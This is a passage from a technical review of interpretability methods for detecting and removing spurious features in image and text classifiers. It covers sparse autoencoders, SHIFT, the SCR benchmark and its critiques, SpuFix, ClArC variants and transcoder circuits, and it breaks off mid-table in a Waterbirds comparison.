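| Resizing | 3 | 33% | 63.4% |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11% | 23.8% |
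| Aperture | 17 | 6% | 11.9% |

A network can encode a property without using it, so they also measured how much the traces interfere with recognition. In one test, they used the network's features to match a photograph with one of the same subject taken by a different type of camera. The success rate changed by 3.5 percentage points depending on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original. The effect is small for this network, but it could matter more where each class comes from its own camera. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale pictures during training reduced the difference to 1.6 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point.

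Training on ImageNet-21k made networks more sensitive to these traces, probably because compression settings correlate more strongly with the classes in ImageNet-21k than in the usual ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet-21k had nevertheless done well in Neuhaus and colleagues' test with visible cues such as feeders and graffiti, so a good result on that kind of test doesn't rule out sensitivity to traces of the camera.

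Networks can also use frequency content, or how finely the brightness varies across a picture. Stojnić and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks, including some trained on all of ImageNet, relied on such patterns. A zebra's stripes stand out in the frequency spectrum. A unit that responded to this property would respond most strongly to pictures of zebras, and a person would probably label it "zebra".

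Stojnić and colleagues did not test any feature-inspection tool, and their linear classifiers need a label for each property. Those labels are easier to get than labels for feeders, because the auditor can create them by recompressing or resizing the pictures. The classifiers' accuracy rose in the early layers of the ordinary ResNet-50 and then fell, but in the network with strong planted correlations it kept rising to the last layers, where the network forms its prediction.

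An auditor can also test the network's predictions without inspecting its features. The auditor can compress, resize, sharpen or blur the same test pictures in several ways to see whether the predictions depend on the processing. A camera's signature is harder to alter convincingly, so to test for it the auditor needs photographs of the same subjects taken with different cameras.

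## Sparse dictionaries and the editing of a text classifier

Single units can be polysemantic, and an auditor can compute a concept activation vector only for a cue they have already named. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to avoid both problems. An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If each entry responds to one thing, an auditor can inspect the entries that matter to a prediction and switch off those unrelated to the task.

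Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse dictionaries to edit a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. The classifier relied heavily on the person's gender, and they removed most of that reliance without using gender labels. Researchers also train sparse dictionaries on image models, as the next section describes.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activity

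A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of activations x in every layer. An SAE rewrites that list as

x = f_1(x)·v_1 + f_2(x)·v_2 + … + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a dictionary feature, a vector of length 1 in the layer's activation space. f_i(x) is the strength of that feature for this token and is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε(x) is the error term, the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. Marks and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features as the layer has units.

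Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ · (|f_1(x)| + |f_2(x)| + …)

The reconstruction x̂ is everything on the right of the first equation except the error term. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises activity in the dictionary, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ (0.1 in this study) sets the balance between the two.

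The second part should separate what polysemantic units mix. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that networks often store more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition, so a single unit has to serve several of them. Suppose a layer has two units and stores nursing as the direction (1, 0), teaching as (0, 1) and female pronouns as (0.6, 0.8). Both units respond to female pronouns as well as to a profession. A token with nursing at strength 1 and female pronouns at strength 2 has the activations (2.2, 1.6). A dictionary with all three directions can reproduce these exactly in more than one way:

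| Decomposition | Sum of strengths | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × nursing + 2.0 × female pronouns | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 × nursing + 1.6 × teaching | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The first has a lower loss, so training favours it. Setting the female-pronoun feature to zero then leaves (1, 0), which represents nursing alone. Ablating a single unit can't produce this result. Removing the first unit leaves (0, 1.6), which looks like teaching, and removing the second leaves (2.2, 0), which exaggerates nursing.

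The sparsity penalty can also make a dictionary split concepts wrongly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig" needs only one active feature per pig instead of two. For the same reason, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. An auditor who ablated only the main feature for a cue would leave the cue in place wherever other features had absorbed it.

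### From ablation effects to a circuit

With dictionaries this large, the auditor first has to find the features that affect the prediction. The direct test is ablation:

effect of f on x = m(x with f set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is any number computed from the model's output. For a classifier, Marks and colleagues suggest the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, which rises as the classifier gets worse. A positive effect then means the feature was helping the classifier.

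Ablating every feature separately would require a separate run of the model for each one. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effect from the gradient, or slope, of m with respect to the feature:

estimated effect = −f(x) × (slope of m with respect to f)

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once. The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the feature's actual value and zero. Suppose a classifier computes a score of nursing + 1.5 × female pronouns and converts it into a probability of "nurse" with the logistic function. For the token above, the score is 4, the probability is 0.98, and m is 0.018. Without the female-pronoun feature, the score is 1, the probability is 0.73, and m is 0.313, so the true effect is 0.295. But the estimate is only 0.054, because the probability is already near 1 at the feature's actual value and m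 is almost flat there. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced values of the feature, starting from zero, gives a much closer estimate of 0.33.

Marks and colleagues found that the single-slope estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the ten-point version.

They then assembled a circuit in four steps:

1. Treat each dictionary feature and each error term as a node.
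2. Estimate each node's effect at every token, add up the effects within a text, and average over the texts.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each link between two nodes, and keep the links that exceed a second threshold.

A link's effect is the change in the earlier feature, multiplied by how strongly the later feature responds to that change, multiplied by how strongly m responds to the later feature.

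To check the method, they built circuits for a grammar task in which the model must choose between "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit of single units needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours the dictionaries, because each error term counts as one node but contains everything the dictionary missed at that point in the network. When they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, performance collapsed. They also annotated an 86-node circuit by hand for one of the harder sentence types, and it accounted for only 21% of performance.

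### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues call their editing method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

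This is a worst case, because most methods for reducing reliance on a spurious cue need at least some examples in which the cue doesn't match the class, and this training set has none. This can happen in practice when each class comes from a different source, for example if all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital.

The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, using the biased training set.
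2. Compute the circuit behind the classifier's predictions. It contained 67 dictionary features.
3. Inspect each feature by reading the passages of ordinary text that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
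4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

The table gives the results on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
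|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 units chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly classified by gender. Ablating the 55 features raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Further training on the same biased biographies raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. This training probably helped because the features that carried gender had been ablated, so the classifier had to rely more on the remaining features.

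The concept bottleneck is a classifier that uses only how closely each text matches a list of named concepts. It also doesn't need balanced data, and its results were fairly close to SHIFT's before the further training.

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with single units but could interpret almost none of them, so they used the balanced set to pick the 55 units that contributed most to gender accuracy. Worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%, even though this selection used gender labels that SHIFT doesn't need. The result is evidence that dictionary features work better than single units, but 55 units may be too few, since the grammar circuit needed about 1,500.

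Marks and colleagues chose 55 dictionary features in the same way. This selection matched the human one on profession accuracy but had lower accuracy on the worst group, and they conclude that their judgements about relevance were highly informative. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43. Even a careless judge would have removed most of the same features. The comparison does not include 55 features drawn at random from the circuit, which would show how much the judgements added.

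### Whether the auditor needs to know the cue

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unintended cue in advance. The procedure doesn't require knowing the cue, since the judge only decides whether a feature is relevant to profession. But the judges in this experiment were the researchers, who had chosen gender as the cue and built the training set around it. They would have recognised a feature for "she" as a problem immediately. Prior knowledge can change such judgements, as it did in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study. A fair test would use judges who know the task but not the cue, and would include some classifiers without a planted cue.

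Features were also unusually easy to judge in this task. It had two classes and one cue, and 82% of the circuit was irrelevant. With more classes, a feature could be spurious for one class and core for another, like the mountain unit in the ImageNet studies. Even with two classes, some features would be hard to judge, such as one for "hospital" in nurses' biographies.

Gender is also unusually visible in text. Marks, the paper's first author, later pointed to a result in which just deleting gendered words from the biographies did well on the same task. He concluded that the task was easier than he had expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated task. He also wrote that he isn't sure interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation, but he was impressed that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate it.

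SHIFT is therefore good evidence that an audit can remove spurious features, but weak evidence that it can discover them, which was also the hardest step in the earlier methods.

### A benchmark made from SHIFT

In SHIFT, a person must judge every feature, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the judgement in two ways, with a language model and with a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations). Karvonen and colleagues adopted the probe for spurious correlation removal (SCR), one of the eight tests in SAEBench.

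SCR starts with a classifier trained on perfectly biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. A probe trained to predict gender ranks the dictionary features by how much they contribute to its answer. The test sets the top 5 to 500 features to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

SCR score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

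A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the ablation closed the whole gap. For profession accuracy in the SHIFT experiment, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Ablating the features chosen with gender labels also gives 0.86, although worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower, so the score can hide a difference that matters to an auditor.

The benchmark has eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the cue. The other four are pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the cue. The probe always receives labels for the cue, so SCR measures whether a dictionary isolates a known cue in a few features. It can't show whether an auditor would have discovered that cue.

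Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once, had the best SCR scores. The original design had the worst. For most designs, larger dictionaries scored lower, probably because they split a broad concept like gender into many narrow features. Ablating more features didn't generally remove this disadvantage. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. An auditor therefore can't assume that the largest dictionary, or the one that reconstructs activations best, will isolate a cue best. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) supports this, since SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions preserved them about as well as other SAEs but had notably lower SCR scores.

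*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the main tests in SAEBench, including SCR. Chanin, who had helped to create SAEBench, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, so he could measure how well each one recovered the true features. He also built a perfect dictionary from the true features. When ten features were ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than the perfect dictionary.

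The result also depends on how many features the test ablates. With ten features ablated, the rank correlation between the SCR score and the dictionary's true quality was +0.65. It fell to −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so in both cases better dictionaries tended to score worse. This may be because a perfect dictionary can represent the whole cue in a single feature, so further ablations remove other information, perhaps including evidence for the right class.

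Tests on Gemma-2-2B showed similar problems. With 500 ablated features, SCR scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten, scores fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR.

Chanin's audit shows that how much a classifier improves after editing is a poor measure of the dictionary's quality, which weakens the 2025 rankings but not the SHIFT result. Marks and colleagues measured whether an edited classifier got better at its task, and that improvement is real whether or not the dictionary recovered the true features.

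Researchers were still using the score, however. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), from the same month as Chanin's audit, reports that a new way of training SAEs raised SCR scores at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active per token. In August 2026, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still described a higher SCR score as the sign of a better SAE.

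### Missing features and unstable dictionaries

Researchers also disagree about how much of a network an SAE describes. In Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They acknowledge that anything in the error term remains uninterpretable, and ablating dictionary features doesn't remove it. Even a small share of the variance can matter, because a cue that appears in few texts adds little to the variance but may decide the prediction when it appears. Little of the gender cue seems to have survived in the SHIFT experiment, since gender accuracy fell to 52.0%. But the researchers needed gender labels to check this, so an auditor who didn't know the cue couldn't run the same check.

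In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data with known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Chanin's SAEs did better on a different measure. When he matched each dictionary feature to a true one, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Results on such tests depend on how the researchers construct the data, so we can't infer from either figure how many features an SAE misses in a real language model. Chanin also reports that dictionaries with random features did as well as trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on several standard tasks, including editing the model's behaviour. If that holds more widely, a successful edit doesn't show that the dictionary found the concepts the model uses.

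Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. An auditor who reads only one dictionary may therefore miss a cue that appears as a clear feature in another. Training several dictionaries and pooling the suspicious features would help, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and the number of features to judge.

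Brzozowski and Chung trace part of the problem to the two directions that an SAE learns for each feature. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction, v_i above, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two can diverge during ordinary training. They call the dot product of the two directions the alignment score. Many features score close to 1, but a substantial fraction score close to 0. Features with higher scores were more likely to reappear in a second dictionary (correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier for a language model to describe (0.32).

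Their method forces the alignment score to equal 1 for every feature. This made dictionaries from different runs more similar and almost eliminated features that never activate, which made up about 20% of a small standard dictionary. They tested it on only two small language models. Similar dictionaries could also still have the same gaps.

### Comparisons with plain linear probes

Another objection is that simpler methods may do the same job. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, under several difficult conditions such as little training data or wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations, but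 simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. In a blog post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that the apparent advantage of SAEs disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative. They also note that earlier successes, including SHIFT, each examined a single example and compared SAEs with alternatives of varying quality.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. This resembles the problem of spurious cues, since a detector that relied on an accidental feature of its training data would fail on the new prompts. SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need little compute, even though a detector limited to a few meaningful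 features might have been expected to generalise better. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Marks replied that this experiment doesn't test SAEs fairly. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a probe generalise better, because the experiment only restricts the probe to a few features and nobody uses what those features mean. He thinks a fair test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. This objection is reasonable for auditing, where the reason to use a dictionary is to let a person judge the features.

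A member of the DeepMind team answered that the decision rested on more than one experiment. He said that several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, that problems such as absorption and missing features had emerged, and that the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also thought the gap between the two kinds of probe suggested that the dictionary lacked the right concepts. That argument has some force for auditors too, since they can't remove a cue that has no feature in the dictionary.

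The participants agree more about what SAEs are good for. One of the DeepMind researchers compared them to clustering, which makes partial sense of activations and can suggest hypotheses, and Marks largely accepted this description. They still disagree about which uses matter most. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases like SHIFT, where somebody knows the problem but has no data that separate it from the intended behaviour. Another participant doubted that such cases are common, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the data instead.

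That doubt applies to the gender example, because an auditor who suspects gender can label a few hundred unrelated texts by gender and find a direction for it with a linear probe or a difference of averages. SHIFT has a clearer advantage when a cue is hard to describe or examples of it are hard to collect, but neither was true in the test.

### Where this stands in late 2026

Researchers continue to work on SAEs. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that SAEs already partly work and deserve further improvement, but admits that they had not helped at all in agarriga's own research. Results on related tasks, such as steering a language model's output, are also contested. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple methods steer better than SAEs, but a later paper, mentioned on the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone*, reports the opposite,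 judging by its title.

For removing spurious cues, the strongest result is still an edit to one classifier built on a 70-million-parameter model. No published version of SHIFT seems to have used judges who didn't know the cue. The main benchmark derived from SHIFT supplies the cue, and one of the benchmark's creators no longer supports it. An auditor can reasonably use a sparse dictionary to look for possible spurious cues, alongside simpler methods such as searching the training data. Marks reports that such searching was a good alternative in a separate auditing exercise with language models. If the auditor can collect labelled examples of a suspected cue, a linear probe takes fewer resources and is at least as well supported.

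## Removing spurious features from image classifiers

SHIFT removed one cue from a text classifier with two classes. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and a feature that is spurious for one may be core for another, so switching it off everywhere can hurt accuracy on the classes that need it. Researchers have tried editing a single class score, editing a whole layer, and ablating entries in a sparse dictionary. They have also retrained networks on better-balanced data, which doesn't require inspecting the learned features.

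### Subtracting a cue from one class score

Neuhaus and colleagues developed a method called SpuFix, which uses the neural PCA components that they had marked as spurious by hand. Since the components' contributions add up to the class score, they can subtract the spurious ones and leave the rest alone:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

The sum runs over the components marked spurious for class k, and α_l(x) is the amount component l adds to the score of picture x. The method subtracts only positive contributions because Neuhaus and colleagues think negative ones have a different meaning.

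In the two-unit example from the section on human annotation, the feeder component contributed 2.1 to the picture with a feeder and −0.7 to each picture without one. SpuFix lowers the feeder picture's score from 4.8 to 2.7 and leaves the others at 2.0. The feeder still adds 0.7 because the method measures contributions relative to the class average, and a quarter of the pictures in that average show a feeder. If half the pictures showed one, SpuFix would remove only half of the feeder's effect. The method therefore works best on cues that appear in a small share of a class's training pictures.

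To fix a model other than the robust ResNet-50 in which they found the components, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its penultimate layer that best matches each component:

b_l = Σ_s α_l(x_s) · (ψ(x_s) − ψ̄), scaled to length 1

Here ψ(x_s) lists the new model's unit contributions to the class score for training picture x_s, and ψ̄ is their average over the class. The direction b_l points towards the activations of pictures in which the robust model found a lot of the feeder, and away from those of pictures with no feeder. If a class has several spurious components, the matched directions may overlap. The method then uses least squares to work out how much of each direction a picture contains, so that it doesn't subtract the shared part twice. The transfer needs the ImageNet training pictures but no new labels or retraining.

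The AUC in this table is the average over the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, the test set of images that show a spurious cue without the class object.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
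| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet-50 gained the most. Its AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. For "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. The initial value means that the model usually gave a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a test image of a flagpole. Most models pre-trained on larger collections gained less than 0.01 on average, though a ViT-B gained over 0.05 on five classes, including "flagpole", "puck" and "bookshop".

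Neuhaus and colleagues consider the robust model's 0.6-point loss of accuracy partly a good sign. In classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often outside the cropped test picture, so a model could only classify the picture correctly by using the spurious cue. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means ordinary accuracy can't distinguish a harmful edit from a successful one in these classes.

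The test is partly circular, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the same components to choose the test pictures and to define the fix. So they also tried SpuFix on their 30 pictures of feeders, canal scenes and flags, which they had chosen without using any model. The robust ResNet-50's mistakes fell from 21 to 7, and its average probability of "flagpole" for the flags fell from 0.70 to 0.05. This is good evidence that the fix works on the robust model, but they don't report the same check for the models they transferred it to.

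SpuFix takes almost no effort to apply, and Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet model. But for the strongest models, it closes only a small part of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1. The matched direction may capture only part of how a different network encodes the cue. SpuFix also does not remove cues that aren't among the 322 on the list.

### Projecting out a concept activation vector

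SpuFix depends on the simple sum in the penultimate layer. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, can edit any layer. Its projective version, P-ClArC, removes the CAV for a cue from the layer's activations:

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Here a is a picture's activations, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of pictures without the cue. After the edit, every picture's activations have the same component along v as z, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell pictures apart.

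Suppose the CAV for feeders is (0.6, 0.8) and the average picture without a feeder has activations (1, 1). A picture with a feeder and activations (2.2, 2.6) lies 2 units along the CAV from that average, and the edit moves it back to (1, 1), as intended. But a picture with no feeder and an unusually clear view of the bird might have activations (1.6, 1.0). The edit changes these to about (1.38, 0.71), although there was no cue to remove. This happens because the direction for the bird's shape isn't at right angles to the CAV.

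A related method, A-ClArC, instead adds the cue to every picture, which also makes the cue useless for telling classes apart. The later layers then need further training to adjust. P-ClArC can work without further training if the cue appears in only one class, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. If the developer trains the network further, the layers before the edit must stay frozen, or the network may learn to represent the cue along a new direction that the edit misses. A third version, RR-ClArC, trains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue, and according to Delzer and Bender it generally outperforms the other two.

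All versions depend on an accurate CAV. To avoid the entanglement described in the section on TCAV, Delzer and Bender fit the CAV on pictures from a single class, with and without the cue, so that it doesn't pick up the traits of the class itself. They also favour a pattern CAV over the weights of a linear classifier:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

The label q is 1 for pictures with the cue and 0 for the rest. With these labels, the formula reduces to the difference between the average activations of the two sets. This is the simple CAV that also gave steadier TCAV scores.

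In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much better the pattern CAV matches the change in activations that a cue causes. They made pairs of pictures that differed only in whether the cue was present, then compared the resulting change with each CAV. For light reflections added to photographs of skin lesions, the average cosine similarity was 0.617 for the pattern CAV and 0.343 for the classifier weights. The pattern CAV's similarity fell to 0.469 when they computed it from ordinary pictures in the dataset, which most auditors would have to use because they lack matched pairs.

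Even when a change has a cosine similarity of 0.617 to the removed direction, about 79% of its length remains after the projection (√(1 − 0.617²) ≈ 0.79). Some of this remainder is unrelated to the reflection, since an added object also covers part of the picture, but it may still contain enough of the cue for later layers to use.

### Correcting only when the cue is present

P-ClArC assumes that clean pictures don't vary along the CAV. Bareeva and colleagues also found that, in a ResNet-18 trained to classify skin lesions, clean pictures varied considerably along the reflection CAV, and those with pale skin or white patches scored particularly high. Projecting out the CAV therefore also removes information about the skin.

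Their alternative, R-ClArC, applies the same projection only when a condition holds. The network first processes the picture as usual. If the condition is met, the later layers run again on the corrected activations. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the cue, that a separate detector finds the cue in the picture, or both. Checking the predicted class protects other classes that need the feature. For example, if a network uses the stripes of a hurdle to recognise horses, correcting only pictures classified as horses lets it still use stripes to recognise zebras.

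The researchers tested the versions on ISIC2019, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, where they corrected for plasters, skin markings and reflections. They also made a test set with a reflection added to every picture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and test pictures | Original | P-ClArC, always on | If class predicted | If cue detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
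| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18, reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The permanent correction lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points. For two of the three networks, it also lowered accuracy on the pictures with reflections, which it was supposed to improve. Requiring both conditions kept clean accuracy within one point of the original, but it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with reflections by only 0.2 points. Correcting by predicted class alone raised accuracy on those pictures more for all three networks, but lowered clean accuracy by up to 6.7 points.

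Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently beat the uncorrected networks on pictures with reflections. Most of their results support this, but the version that relies on the cue detector lowered the ResNet-18's score from 50.1% to 46.2%. They acknowledge that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should.

Experiments with artificial birds show the same trade-off more sharply. In one, ten background objects appeared only in pictures of one of the ten classes. Projecting out all ten directions reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing, while the conditional versions kept it above 92%.

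In another experiment, they trained networks to choose the wrong one of two classes whenever a green box appeared. For the ResNet-18, correcting when the detector found the box raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. For the VGG-16, no version of the correction raised accuracy on images with the box above the original 27.3%, although the conditional versions kept clean accuracy above 95%. High clean accuracy after an edit may therefore mean only that the edit did very little.

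### Ablating dictionary features in a vision transformer

A projection removes everything along one direction, including information about pale skin. A sparse dictionary might separate reflections from pale skin, so that an auditor could ablate the reflections without losing the information about pale skin.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes such a method for vision transformers. The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and annotated about 6,600 features by hand across three models. They showed features and ordinary units to 16 non-experts without saying which were which. The participants rated the features considerably easier to interpret in every layer.

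To find the features behind a prediction, the researchers build a circuit backwards from the class score:

1. In the last layer, keep the few features that contribute most to the score.
2. In the layer before, keep the features with the strongest links to those already chosen.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

They estimate the strength of a link from gradients, much as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT, and correct for the noisy gradients that transformers tend to produce. They combine each feature's effect over all of an image's tokens to keep the circuit readable. When they set everything outside the circuit to its median value, the remaining features preserved 94.1% of a supervised transformer's class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61.4% for circuits of single units.

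For "freight car", the circuit of one photograph contained features for graffiti, containers and wheels, which together activated a freight car feature in a later layer. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature. They did the same for six other ImageNet classes, using one photograph and ablating one feature per class. On Spurious ImageNet, the average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached an AUC of 0.917 with the same accuracy.

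This is an impressive result for seven ablated features, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can discover spurious features. The researchers chose classes with cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already published, and for each class they picked a photograph that showed the cue. The classes may also be unusually easy to fix. SpuFix gained 0.063 on these seven, compared with less than 0.01 over all 100 classes for the similar transformers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. The researchers describe SpuFix as an upper bound, but another method could do better.

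### Transcoder circuits and the Waterbirds test

An SAE describes the activity of a layer, so finding links between its features requires running pictures through the network. Chen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the computation inside the layers. For each layer l, a transcoder turns the input x_l of the layer's main processing block into a sparse list of feature strengths z_l. It then predicts the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

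z_l = φ(E_l x_l)
predicted output of layer l = D_1→l z_1 + D_2→l z_2 + … + D_l→l z_l

E_l and D are learned tables of weights, and φ sets most of the feature strengths to zero. The weights are the same for every picture, so Chen and colleagues can read directly from the tables how strongly one feature feeds into another.

Chen and colleagues propose to find spurious features automatically by comparing the weight of the link from a feature to the feature that represents the class with how often the two are active together in varied pictures of the class. A strong link from a feature that rarely appears with the class suggests a spurious correlation. They call a feature causal if it has a strong link and often appears with the class.

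In an ImageNet transformer, the rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and the feeder for "hummingbird". Both were already on Neuhaus and colleagues' list, and Chen and colleagues present the match as support for their method. The match is a reasonable first check, but two known examples can't show how often the rule misses a cue or flags a harmless feature. The rule would also probably mislabel ice hockey players as causal for the class "puck", because they appear in most of its pictures. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by combining pictures from three collections, which helps only if the collections differ in how often the cue appears.

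They tested removal on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier trained on it tends to learn the background, and usually does worst on waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer of a CLIP transformer, then edited it as follows:

1. Find the circuit for training pictures with water in the background.
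2. Find the circuit for training pictures with land in the background.
3. Keep the features that appear in both circuits, on the assumption that they identify the bird.
4. Set the features that appear in only one circuit to their average values, on the assumption that they represent the background.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with the same procedure using two kinds of SAE, and with SpLiCE, which rewrites CLIP's final representation as a sparse combination of named concepts. For SpLiCE, a person removed concepts related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". As a control, they ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features.

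| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
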